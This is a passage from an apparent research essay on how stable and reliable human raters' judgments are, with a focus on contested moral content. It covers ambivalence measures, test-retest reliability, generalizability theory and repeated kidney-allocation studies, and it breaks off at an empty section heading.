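Psychologists were reaching similar conclusions about choices unrelated to politics. Paul Slovic's 1995 article "The Construction of Preference" argues that people often work out a preference when asked for one, rather than recalling one they already have, and that the way of asking affects the result. The standard example is a pair of bets, one offering a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet but, when asked to price both, put a higher price on the riskier one. Naming a price draws attention to the money at stake, while choosing draws more attention to the odds. Similarly, a rater might prefer reply A when she sees two replies side by side, yet give reply B the higher score when she sees each alone.

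A constructed preference is a judgment that someone puts together from whatever considerations are in mind at the time. Timothy Wilson and Sara Hodges called attitudes "temporary constructs" that people draw from a large and internally conflicted store of ideas. That store can be stable even if the judgments people make from it vary. But a constructed preference doesn't prove that someone has firm values, since a person who had never considered the matter would also have to construct an answer.

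People recall some judgments instead of constructing them afresh. According to a rival theory, they update a running verdict as they learn about something and recall that verdict when asked. Zaller and Feldman accept that this probably happens when people judge politicians, but they knew of no evidence that it happened with policies, which they thought too numerous and obscure for people to keep track of. That is plausible for the level of government services but less so for assisted dying, on which a devout rater may have reached a verdict decades ago and can recall it whatever else comes to mind. Zaller and Feldman allow for people whose considerations all favor the same side, and Zaller later acknowledged that his fuller model of public opinion overlooks attitudes that are harder for politicians and the media to shape.

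### Torn or indifferent?

A score in the middle of a scale can come from a rater with strong feelings on both sides or from one with hardly any feelings. Researchers distinguish the two by asking about each side separately. In *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, Priester and Petty (1996) asked students to rate their negative thoughts and feelings about something while ignoring any positive ones, and to rate the positive ones while ignoring any negative ones. Both ratings ran from 0 (none) to 10 (the maximum).

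The researcher then combines the positive rating, P, and the negative rating, N. Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin proposed a widely used formula in 1995:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

One formula for ambivalence is based on the idea that people are more ambivalent when their positive (P) and negative (N) reactions are similar in strength, and more ambivalent still when both are strong. It takes the average strength of the two reactions, (P + N)/2, and subtracts the gap between them, |P − N|. A rater with P = N = 5 scores 5 and is torn, while a rater with P = N = 1 scores 1 and is close to indifferent. Both would choose the midpoint on an ordinary scale from bad to good.

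Other formulas can give quite different results. Kalman Kaplan's 1972 formula reduces to twice the weaker side, so the stronger side doesn't affect the result. Irwin Katz and his colleagues multiplied the two sides together.

| P | N | Thompson, Zanna and Griffin | Kaplan | Katz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |

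The formulas differ most for someone with a firm conviction and a real reservation, such as a rater with P = 5 and N = 2. Compared with a lukewarm rater at P = N = 2, she is less ambivalent on the first formula, equally ambivalent on Kaplan's and more ambivalent on Katz's. In Priester and Petty's data, a stronger main side made people feel less conflicted only when their opposing rating was 0 or 1. At higher opposing ratings, the strength of the main side made no detectable difference in how conflicted they felt.

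Another difficulty arises when nearly everyone likes the thing being rated. N is then almost always smaller than P, so the first formula becomes 1.5N − 0.5P, which mostly measures dislike. *Ambivalence versus Valence* recommends keeping the two ratings separate and using regression to estimate the effect of each.

All these formulas are attempts to infer conflict from what people report about each side. Researchers can also measure felt ambivalence by asking people directly whether they feel conflicted. The two are only moderately related. Priester and Petty asked 323 psychology students to rate subjects ranging from legalised abortion to their mothers and White Castle hamburgers. About half an hour before or after the ratings, the students also reported how conflicted, mixed and indecisive they felt. The correlation with the first formula was 0.44, and Thompson and her colleagues had found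 0.40. Correlations of this size leave more than 80% of the variation in felt conflict unexplained.

Ng, See and Wallace (2022), in *When Objective Ambivalence Predicts Subjective Ambivalence*, found a correlation of only 0.09 between objective and subjective ambivalence among 136 students in Singapore who answered questions about flu vaccination. This may be partly because they measured positive and negative reactions by asking whether yearly vaccination made people feel "delightful" or "bored", which probably isn't how most people weigh up a flu jab. Earlier research they review suggests that the two measures agree better when people have both sides of an issue in mind at once or have to choose between two options.

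People can also feel torn without having mixed reactions of their own. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, mention people who disagree with someone they care about, wish they held a different view, or suspect there are counterarguments they haven't heard. A rater might feel torn over the assisted-dying reply only because her sister would hate it.

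People who have taken a side can still have mixed feelings. The University of Florida's *UF Study* (2002) describes research led by Stephen Craig, in which between a quarter and a third of Florida voters had both positive and negative attitudes about when a woman should be able to have a legal abortion. These voters included self-described pro-life and pro-choice people, though the two groups were ambivalent about different circumstances.

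### Conflicting values or too little information?

People may also waver because they don't know enough. The political scientists R. Michael Alvarez and John Brehm tried to distinguish this uncertainty from ambivalence. They reasoned that uncertain people should answer more consistently as they learn more, while people whose values conflict should not. Someone can read a great deal about foetal development without getting any closer to deciding how it weighs against a woman's control of her own body. Alvarez and Brehm define ambivalence as a conflict between things that people can't measure on a common scale, which more information won't resolve.

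To test this, they used a model that estimates how variable people's answers are as well as which way they lean (a heteroskedastic probit model). In simplified form,

P(yes) = Φ(m / s)

where m is how far a person's values and background lean towards yes, s is how widely their answers spread around that leaning, and Φ is the S-shaped curve that turns the result into a probability. If m is 1 and s is 1, the probability of a yes is 84%. If s is 2, it falls to 69%, and if s is 4, to 60%. The model lets s depend on things such as how much people know and whether their values conflict, so a researcher can check whether people who know more have a smaller s.

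In a 1995 study, Alvarez and Brehm concluded that Americans were ambivalent about abortion. They attributed the extra variability in people's answers to conflict between their values rather than a lack of information. The survey recorded how important people thought the issue was, how informed they felt, and how firm they said their opinion was, according to R Documentation's *AbortionAmbivalence*, a description of the data.

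In *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?*, Alvarez and Brehm (1997) applied the same approach to four policies on race and six underlying beliefs, including individualism and authoritarianism. They attributed the variability in answers to uncertainty rather than ambivalence. This supports the method, because a test that always found ambivalence couldn't distinguish it from other causes of variability.

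The model may not be reliable enough to support this conclusion. Luke Keele and David Park reanalysed the abortion data in 2006, and their simulations showed that such models can give badly wrong results if a researcher specifies the part about variability incorrectly. R-bloggers' *The Problem with Testing for Heteroskedasticity in Probit Models* gives a simple demonstration. It uses a logit curve to generate artificial answers in which everyone is equally variable, then analyses them with the model above, which uses a probit curve. The two curves are so similar that researchers often treat them as interchangeable. The analysis nevertheless showed a highly significant difference in variability between people (z = −14), because the model fitted the slight mismatch in shape as a difference in variability.

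*Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit & Probit Coefficients Across Groups* defends this family of models, arguing that they are the best way to compare groups that may differ in variability and that a more limited alternative can itself give biased results. That is a good reason not to assume that everyone is equally variable, but researchers could still mistake a slight error in the model's curve for wavering among the public.

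Another problem is that the model estimates variability from how hard people's answers are to predict from their values and background, not from repeated answers to the same question. Like a reward model, it can't distinguish people who each waver from people who hold fixed but opposite views for reasons the survey didn't ask about. Alvarez and Brehm's result is consistent with many people being torn over abortion, but only repeated answers from the same people could show that they waver.

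### Do ambivalent people change their answers more?

Panel studies, in which researchers interview the same people more than once, test this directly, and the results are mixed. In a review of earlier research, Luttrell and colleagues list two studies in which more ambivalent attitudes were less stable, including a 2005 panel study by Stephen Craig, Michael Martinez and James Kane. They also list three that found no such relationship, including a 2000 study by Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner.

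The theory of sampled considerations can fit both kinds of result. Mixed considerations lead to unstable answers only if a person thinks of different ones each time. An ambivalent rater who always remembers both her belief in a dying man's rights and her horror of helping anyone to die may give the reply a 3 every time she sees it.

Luttrell and colleagues suspected that the effect of ambivalence also depends on how sure people are. In 2016 they had studied students' attitudes to organic food, alcohol and the presidential candidate Mitt Romney. Students who were more certain changed their attitudes less if those attitudes were one-sided, but more if they were mixed.

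Four years later they tested the idea on abortion, using two 1999 telephone surveys of registered Florida voters, taken about four months apart. People said they were pro-choice, pro-life or neutral, or that they didn't know. Of the 418 who answered both times, 75% gave the same answer. Of the 104 who changed, 41 switched between pro-choice and pro-life. In the first survey, people also said how far they agreed that they sometimes had "mixed feelings and beliefs" about abortion, and how far they thought their views were "absolutely correct".

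Among people who were most certain they were right, those with more mixed feelings were more likely to change their answers. Each extra point on the five-point scale of mixed feelings multiplied the odds of a change by about 1.5. Among people who were much less certain, mixed feelings made no significant difference. The more surprising result from 2016, that certainty made ambivalent people's answers less stable, appeared only as a faint trend that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.33).

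A person can have mixed feelings about an issue and still be certain that their views are correct. For example, someone may have thought about abortion for years and become convinced that both sides have a point. Luttrell and colleagues suggest that certainty makes people trust whichever reaction comes to mind, so someone with mixed reactions confidently reports one of them on one day and the opposite on another. The teacher who spoke emphatically about school spending would fit this description.

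The survey also asked people whether they sometimes felt "torn" between the two sides. Their answers correlated only moderately (0.46) with their answers to the question about mixed feelings. People who felt torn were also more likely to change their answers, but regardless of how certain they were. This contrast between the two questions is tentative, because each measure was a single question and the two used different scales.

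These results seem to contradict Zaller and Feldman's finding that conflict within one interview hardly predicts instability. The findings may differ because the researchers measured different things. Zaller and Feldman counted the conflicting remarks people made during the interview. The Florida survey asked people whether they *sometimes* had mixed feelings, so their answers could also draw on other days. People may be poor at noticing a conflict while answering but better at remembering that they have felt differently before.

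Two interviews are not enough to tell why 104 people changed their answers. Some may have resolved their doubts over those four months and permanently settled on one side, while others may have been just as ambivalent in June as in January and given a different honest answer each time. Luttrell and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations. In their 2016 studies, they had several questions on each attitude and could estimate measurement error, and the pattern remained after they accounted for it.

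## What can asking the same question again separate?

Repeating a question is the direct way to find out how much of a person's answer lasts from one occasion to the next. That is a first step towards explaining changes like those in the Florida survey.

### The parts of a rating

Imagine that raters score a set of AI replies from 0 to 100 for appropriateness, and that every rater scores every reply at least twice. A statistician can treat each score as a sum:

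score = overall average + item + rater + rater-by-item + residual

The item part is how far a reply's average rating across raters is above or below the overall average. The rater part is how generous or strict a rater is across all replies. The rater-by-item part is a rater's lasting view of a particular reply that the first two parts don't account for. The residual is whatever is left, and it changes each time the rater is asked.

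Say the overall average is 50 and most raters like the assisted-dying reply (+12). One rater is strict (−8) but believes firmly that a dying man is entitled to the facts (+15), so her lasting score for the reply is 69. In March something raises her rating 6 points above that, to 75, and in April something else lowers it 9 points below, to 60.

With enough raters, replies and repeats, a statistician can estimate how much each of these parts varies, but nobody can separate the parts within a single score. The table gives invented variances (average squared distances from the mean).

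| Part | Variance | Same for one rater's two ratings of a reply? | Same for two raters' ratings of a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Rater | 100 | Yes | No |
| Rater-by-item | 150 | Yes | No |
| Residual | 150 | No | No |

The correlation between two ratings is the variance they share divided by the total variance, 600. Two ratings of a reply by the same person correlate at (200 + 100 + 150)/600 = 0.75, while ratings by two different people correlate at 200/600 = 0.33. Lasting differences between people account for the gap.

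Many researchers instead correlate a rater's first list of scores with her second, or with another rater's list. A rater's general strictness doesn't affect these correlations, because it shifts all her scores by the same amount. The figures become 350/500 = 0.70 for the same rater and 200/500 = 0.40 for different raters.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports correlations within and between people who rated unfamiliar faces twice. For gender, each person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87 and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79, so raters shared nearly all of the stable differences in how they rated the faces. For how dominant the faces looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so much of the stable difference was particular to each rater.

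This way of dividing up scores is called generalizability theory, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces to work by Lee Cronbach and colleagues in 1972. Older test theory had a single error term, and generalizability theory has one for each source of variation. Researchers can therefore work out what they would gain from more raters or more repeats. If n raters each score a reply m times, the reliability of the reply's average score is

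200 / (200 + 100/n + 150/n + 150/(n × m))

The average score from ten raters has a reliability of 0.83 if each scores once and 0.86 if each scores twice. Twenty raters scoring once give 0.91. A developer who wants only the average therefore gains more by paying for new raters than by asking the same ones again, which may be another reason why so few people ask twice. But extra raters don't help a developer learn what one particular rater thinks of a particular reply. Asking that rater again does, since a single score from her has a reliability of 0.75 and the average of three has 0.90.

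### Why one rating from each person is not enough

If each rater scores each reply only once, her view of the reply can't be separated from momentary variation in her scoring. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own design, which had one observation for each combination of conditions.

In the invented data, a researcher without repeat ratings could estimate only that lasting views and momentary variation add up to 300. Lasting views might account for 290 of that, or for only 10. Two raters' scores would correlate at 0.33 either way, and adding a thousand more raters would not change that. A second rating from the same person would distinguish the two cases, because it would correlate with the first at 0.98 if lasting views accounted for 290 and at 0.52 if they accounted for 10.

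Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* describes a study in which people decided whether adverts broke Google's rules. The study collected thousands of labels, but nobody labelled the same advert twice, and the statistical model for such data has only an item part, a rater part and random noise. Applied to the invented scores, that model would count all 300 as noise, although half of it is views that people would express again next month. This matters more for assisted dying than for adverts, where Google wants everyone to apply one policy.

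Chew, Eckman and colleagues (*From Ground Truth to Measurement*, 2026) include the rater's own view in their model of labelling. They tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had said whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first and explained why. Two months later, the same four judged all the answers and explanations, including their own, without being told who had written each one.

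When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error of other items. This result is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous items from the pattern of answers. When they counted only answers that raters later rejected as their own mistakes, the odds of error for ambiguous items were 0.68 times those for other items. Raters seem to have found their own readings of ambiguous sentences coherent, even where others disagreed. However, accepting an answer that comes with a reason is easier than reaching it again from scratch, and the study had only four raters. Raters also reviewed each of their answers only once, so the researchers could not distinguish a shift in interpretation from a lapse during the review.

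Some pairs of raters regularly accepted each other's explanations. Chew and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that several readings were valid, since two people may share a bad habit, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences. The same caution applies to the rater-by-item part of any score, because it includes repeated guesses and misreadings as well as moral convictions. Chew and colleagues attribute momentary variation to things like fatigue, distraction and hunger, but the residual isn't all error, since it would also include a torn rater's swings from one side to the other.

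### Measures for labels and for scales

For labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the simplest measure is the percentage of labels a rater repeats when asked the same question again. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, raters repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, only slightly more often than two different raters agreed (66.7%).

Cohen's kappa corrects the percentage of answers a rater repeats for chance, just as it does for agreement between people. Suppose two raters each judge 100 replies twice and repeat 80 of their answers. The first calls half the replies acceptable each time, so she would repeat 50% of her answers by chance, and her kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The second calls 90 acceptable each time, so she would repeat 82% by chance, and her kappa is −0.11. Her low kappa is informative, because these totals are possible only if she changed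 her answer on every reply she first called unacceptable.

Kappa is undefined for a rater who gives every item the same label both times. She agrees with herself 100% of the time, which is also the rate expected by chance, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) recommends reporting a margin of uncertainty and examining the pattern of disagreements as well as the overall figure. For repeated ratings, examining the pattern means showing which labels people changed from and to.

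On a rating scale, a move from 4 to 5 lowers the percentage repeated as much as a move from 1 to 5. Researchers therefore tend to use an intraclass correlation, which is a ratio of variances like the 0.75 above. It can also detect an overall shift in ratings, which an ordinary correlation misses. If a rater scores four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and later scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1 even though every score changed, while the usual intraclass correlation for exact agreement is 0.77.

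Both kinds of correlation depend on which items the researcher chose. If the replies in the invented data had been more alike, with an item variance of 50 instead of 200, one rater's two ratings would have correlated at 0.67 instead of 0.75, even though the raters were just as steady.

When calculated across raters, Cronbach's alpha, another common statistic, describes the reliability of their average rating, so it rises as researchers add raters. With 50 raters, the invented data would give an alpha of about 0.97, even though any two raters' lists correlate at only 0.40. Honekopp (2006), in *Once more*, argued that experts on facial attractiveness had misread alpha as evidence that people largely share the same standards.

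### How long to wait

If the second rating comes too soon, people may remember the first and repeat it. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes earlier, and 60% got it right. Many would have done so without remembering, because they still held the same view. To account for this, the study compared people who said they remembered with people who said they were guessing, and estimated that 17% had succeeded because of memory. Neither longer gaps within the survey nor a task meant to interfere with memory reduced the effect.

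Memory matters less when raters have many items to keep track of. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, had people rate the beauty of 75 pictures from 1 to 7, each picture paired with a first name. People later rated the pictures again, and also tried to rate them from the names alone. With the picture in view, the standard deviation of the change in rating was 0.91 points. From memory it was 2.23. The researchers assumed that people combine a memory and a fresh impression in the statistically best way, which implies

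1/(fresh impression)² = 1/0.91² − 1/2.23²

This gives a standard deviation of 1.00 for the fresh impression alone, so memory had reduced the measured variation by only about a tenth. Memory was a serious problem when raters saw the same single picture repeatedly, but its effect was small with nine or more pictures.

These figures may be too reassuring for contested-value content. A name is a weaker reminder than the picture itself, and people used an unmarked slider, so they had no number to remember. Raters would probably find it much easier to remember giving a 2 to a reply about a dying father.

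People are less likely to remember their earlier answers after a longer wait. According to *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (2023), most people could not remember their answers after four months or more. But four months is also long enough for someone to change their mind. Abercrombie and colleagues found two earlier studies of language tasks that compared different intervals. One study's intervals ranged from minutes to days, and the other's from a week to a month. In both studies, raters became less consistent as the interval grew. They could have been forgetting their answers, changing their standards, or both.

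Raters' standards can change. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored texts for subjectivity and at first agreed poorly. Two of them later scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, higher than the correlation between either rater's new scores and her own old ones. The simple sum above can't produce this result, because it assumes that two ratings by one person share everything that two people's ratings share, and more. The most likely explanation is that both raters had changed how they understood the task, in much the same way. A researcher who looked only at each rater's consistency over time would have mistaken this improvement for unreliability.

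Harvey and colleagues point out that there is no agreed interval for repeating a question. For contested-value content, two weeks with plenty of other items in between seems a sensible compromise. Abercrombie and colleagues used roughly this approach, though nobody has shown that it is the best one.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* proposes a consistency test that avoids the wait between sessions because it repeats no questions. If a rater prefers reply A to B and B to C, she should also prefer A to C. The test is weak if raters must always pick a winner, because someone choosing at random will pass it 75% of the time. Allowing ties lowers that to 48%. According to the paper, the test also suits only judgements made on one fixed criterion. A rater might prefer A to B for its honesty, B to C for its kindness and C to A for its neutrality. She would fail the test even if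 she had rated carefully, because she cares about three things.

### What a third occasion adds

A single correlation cannot separate unstable opinions from unreliable answers, but the sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 how to do it with a third occasion. If the question is equally reliable each time, the three correlations are

r12 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2

r23 = reliability × stability from 2 to 3

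r13 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2 × stability from 2 to 3

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

If the correlations are 0.6 between neighbouring occasions and 0.5 between the first and the last, the reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72, and the stability over one interval is 0.6 / 0.72, or about 0.83. The reasoning is that unreliability lowers all three correlations equally, while real change builds up over time and so lowers the correlation more over the longer gap. If the correlation doesn't fall over the longer gap, as in Converse's data, the formula counts the whole shortfall from a perfect correlation as unreliability.

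The formula assumes that errors on different occasions are unrelated, which they won't be if people remember their answers. It also assumes that reliability is the same on every occasion; otherwise the result applies only to the middle one. Finally, it assumes that people's next position depends only on their current one.

*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that small departures from this last assumption can badly distort the result. If the true reliability and the stability over each interval are 0.80, stability over both intervals should be 0.64, but it might be 0.75 if some people drift back to their original view. The researcher would then see correlations of 0.64 between adjacent waves and 0.60 between the first and third, and would estimate the reliability at 0.68.

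The estimate also varies a lot between samples, especially when opinions are unstable, because r13 is then small and a slight error in it has a large effect. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* applied Heise's method to 74 adults who took a test about family planning once before a training course and twice afterwards. In a group of that size, a true correlation of 0.5 can easily come out as 0.4. In the example above, that error alone would raise the estimated reliability from 0.72 to 0.90.

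A deeper difficulty is that the formula classifies the same ambivalence differently depending on the interval between ratings. Like Achen's estimates, it counts a torn rater's swings as unreliability if they don't last from one rating to the next. But if one consideration dominates for a year before another replaces it, monthly ratings will make her look as if she had a settled opinion and then changed her mind.

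### Two populations that repeat 80% of their answers

All these figures are averages over raters, so a residual variance of 150 might mean that every rater typically wavers by about 12 points, or that a quarter of them waver by about 24 and the rest not at all.

Yes-or-no ratings show the problem most clearly. Suppose raters judge whether the assisted-dying reply is acceptable and, on a second showing, 80% repeat their answer. This could happen if 60% of them have a fixed view and the other 40% flip a coin, since 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80. It could also happen if everyone has a favoured answer and gives it 88.7% of the time, since 0.887² + 0.113² is also 0.80. In both populations, equal numbers lean each way. The table shows how many people in each would give the same answer every time.

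| Times shown | 60% fixed, 40% coin-flippers | Everyone gives a favoured answer 88.7% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 65% | 62% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 60% | 30% |

The two populations must match at three showings because three yes-or-no answers contain three pairs, and either all three pairs match or exactly one does. If 80% of pairs match, 70% of people must give the same answer all three times, whatever those people are like. Because equal numbers lean each way, each particular sequence, such as yes-no-yes, is also as common in one population as in the other. Three interviews therefore could not separate Converse's coin-tossers from people with definite leanings.

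A fourth showing produces a gap of three percentage points, which researchers would need about 1,000 raters to detect with any confidence. After ten showings, the two populations are much easier to tell apart. Around 38% of the second population would split their answers nine to one, compared with fewer than 1% of the first. About 10% of the first population would split five to five, compared with almost nobody in the second.

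Showing raters the same item ten times is hard to arrange, though. In one afternoon they would remember their answers, and at two-week intervals the study would last more than four months, and some views would change in that time. Repeating many items once each is easier, and it at least shows whether a few raters account for most of the changed answers. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, the sixteen raters each repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels. Someone choosing labels at random would have repeated about 42%, so nobody was simply clicking through. But a generally careful rater may still have no opinion on a particular item.

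Even ten perfect showings would reveal only how often people change their answers. The second population could be people who lean one way but have real reservations, or people with absolute convictions who press the wrong button 11.3% of the time, and the data would be identical. In the first population, where people answer as if flipping a coin, one person may be evenly torn between a dying man's right to choose and the wrongness of helping to end a life, while another has never thought about assisted dying. Both say yes about five times in ten, and a hundred more showings would not distinguish them. A researcher would have to find out something else about them, such as how strongly each feels about either side.

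## How stable are moral judgments when the same case is repeated?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney when only one was available. They held as many as ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 choices, and repeated six of those choices in every session.

Their second, larger study described patients by the years of life they would gain, how many elderly relatives depended on them, how long they had waited, how many hours a week they could work afterwards, and their weight. Each repeated case appeared twice per session, so anyone who finished the study saw it 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the list of features, which made repeated cases harder to recognise. Of the 82 participants, 52 answered at least half of the questions,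 the minimum for inclusion. The researchers kept 19 of the 30 participants in the first study.

Response stability is the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer when shown the same case repeatedly. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and so is someone who picks patient B eight times out of ten. The table shows the results of the second study.

| Repeated case | How all the choices split | Average stability |
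|---|---|---|
| Three easy cases | At least 99 to 1 | 99.0–99.6% |
| Divisive case 1 | 63 to 37 | 85.8% |
| Divisive case 2 | 53 to 47 | 86.4% |
| Divisive case 3 | 72 to 28 | 87.9% |

All six were decisions about who might live, so moral weight alone doesn't make answers unstable. In the first study, only one case divided people about as evenly (59 to 41), and its stability was 89.7%.

Someone with a stability of 86% makes her usual choice 86% of the time, so she will give the same answer on two showings of a case only about 76% of the time. The average rate of repeated answers was higher because some people never wavered, and the published figures imply that participants repeated about 80% of their choices on the divisive cases. Two different people would have made the same choice only 50–60% of the time, so much of the disagreement about these patients came from lasting differences between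 people.

Seeing a case only a few times also inflates a person's score. Someone who answered by coin toss would average about 59% over 20 showings and 66% over six, because whichever answer happens to come up more often counts as the favourite.

Over this many showings, the answers do not fit well with Converse's division of the public into people with fixed opinions and people who answer as if tossing a coin. On each divisive case, between 15 and 23 people never changed their choice. About half of the participants scored from 70% to just short of 100%, a range that someone tossing a coin would reach only about 12% of the time over 20 showings. Most people who wavered seem to have had a leaning. But the score ignores the order of the answers. Someone who chose A for six sessions, then changed her mind for good and chose B for the last four, would score 60%, the same as someone who kept switching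 back and forth but chose A equally often.

### Slow answers and close calls

On the divisive cases, answers that went against a person's usual choice took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the usual choice. If people had changed their choices because they were rushing, the unusual answers should have been the quicker ones. Leaving out every answer that took less than three seconds, or even less than nine, did not raise stability.

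Misclicks are an unlikely explanation too. After each choice, a window asked people to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they changed their answer less than 2% of the time. Some may have clicked through without reading, but the researchers also discarded every session in which someone failed a check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient whose life the transplant would shorten.

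The evidence from timing is weaker than it looks. People who never waver contribute no unusual answers to the comparison, so part of the difference may just be that people who waver are slower in general. The correlation between participants' average response times and their stability was only −0.16.

How close the choice was for each person is a better clue. The researchers used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to each feature, with the same kind of formula as a reward model. A patient's priority score is the sum of the weighted features, and a small gap between the two patients' scores means the choice was close.

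In the case that split people most evenly, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependant and has waited 5 years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependants and has waited 3 years. One participant might give a weight of 0.1 to each year of life, 0.8 to each dependant and 0.2 to each year of waiting, and ignore everything else. Patient A would then score 1.0 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.8 and patient B 2.0 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.6, so the formula gives her a 55% chance of choosing A. If another participant had the same weights but cared three times as much about years of life, A would score 4.8 and B 6.6, and he would have an 86% chance of choosing B.

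On the divisive cases, people with a smaller gap between the two patients' scores made less stable choices (the rank correlation between gap and stability was 0.54). This is partly circular because the answers to the repeated cases helped set the weights, so a person who split her choices on a case would have pulled the two scores closer together.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 404 people, avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from cases that appeared once. Closer calls still went with less stable answers. But with this method, someone who answers at random gets weights near zero, which makes every choice look close. Boerstler and colleagues had dealt with that by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Since each study lacks the other's flaw, the link between close calls and unstable answers is probably real.

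The people who wavered may have been torn, or they may have hardly cared which patient got the kidney. The gap between the two options is close to zero in either case. Boerstler and colleagues raise the possibility of indifference. Someone who is indifferent can pick a different patient each time without any change in her principles.

Slow answers don't necessarily mean that a person is torn, since someone with no preference may also need time to find a reason to choose. Neither study included questions about how strongly people felt about each patient or whether they felt torn.

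Some of the instability may also come from the layout, because both teams reshuffled the features and the patients' positions each time. A participant who always picks the patient on the left when she can't decide would score not much above 50%, even though she would give the same answer every time if the layout stayed the same.

### Do people decide differently from one session to the next?

Both teams also looked beyond the six repeated cases, to all the choices a person made in a session. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session and used it to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million in all. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of the pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people.

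A model trained on about 60 choices only roughly approximates how someone decides. Another 60 choices between different patients would produce a slightly different model, even if the person's way of deciding stayed the same. The first figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people judge a fifth of cases differently from one session to the next.

To estimate how much models would disagree even without any inconsistency in the choices, the researchers simulated a perfectly consistent chooser. It gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, and breaks ties by who has more elderly dependants, then by who will gain more years of life, and so on down a fixed list. The researchers applied this rule to the cases that real participants had seen and trained a separate model on each session's results. Those models agreed 88.6% of the time. So about 11 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement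 would appear even for a perfectly consistent person, which leaves 9 points as evidence of inconsistency.

Even 9 points may be too many. The invented rule is easy to learn because waiting time alone decides about three-quarters of the cases. Someone who consistently balances five features would probably be harder to model from 60 choices.

The comparison with other people is also uneven. Boerstler and colleagues trained the models used there on all of a participant's sessions, which show that person's judgments much more clearly than 60 choices do. They were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others, but the difference in training data may explain some of that small gap.

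### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each patient was described by eight features, including past crimes, drinking habits and the chance that their body would reject the kidney. Of the six repeated cases, the two easiest had one feature favouring one patient and seven favouring the other, while in the two most complicated, four features favoured each patient. People departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case.

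The researchers also calculated each participant's model stability, which is the agreement between models of that participant's separate sessions, corrected for chance much as in Cohen's kappa. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions increased. The researchers then split the participants into four groups at the median of each measure.

| Answers to repeated cases | Models of separate sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
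|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on one feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but began by using more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Gave features different weights in different sessions |

Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for why the people with stable answers came to rely on one feature. These people may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and learn from it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Stable answers also don't necessarily reflect deep convictions, since a rater can apply a rule such as "whoever gains more years" twenty times without thinking about the patients.

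The largest group is the hardest to interpret. Its members may have been changing their values, but a model trained on 60 random answers would also produce different weights each session. They answered faster than the 55 people with unstable answers and stable models, which suggests they deliberated less. Keswani and colleagues also report that the shift in this group's weights increased over the sessions (r = 0.74). Some of that increase comes from the measure itself, which adds each session's change to the previous total and so can only go up.

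These differences affect how well an AI model can predict people's choices. When the researchers trained a model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. When they trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. Any cause of unstable answers would produce higher error, because inconsistent choices are harder to predict.

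The researchers trained models separately on each of four sessions. In the least stable group, the models from three of those sessions were less accurate at predicting choices further ahead. If people drew each answer afresh from the same mix of considerations, next week's choices would be no harder to predict than tomorrow's. So something seems to have changed over time, though it could have been how carefully people answered rather than what they valued.

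Keswani and colleagues analyzed responses from fewer than a third of the people they recruited. Those who kept coming back and passed the checks were presumably more conscientious than average, so ordinary paid raters may change their answers more often. On the other hand, participants knew that their answers would not decide whether a patient lived or died. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that doctors or people with kidney disease might show a different amount of instability, for different reasons.

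### One death to save five

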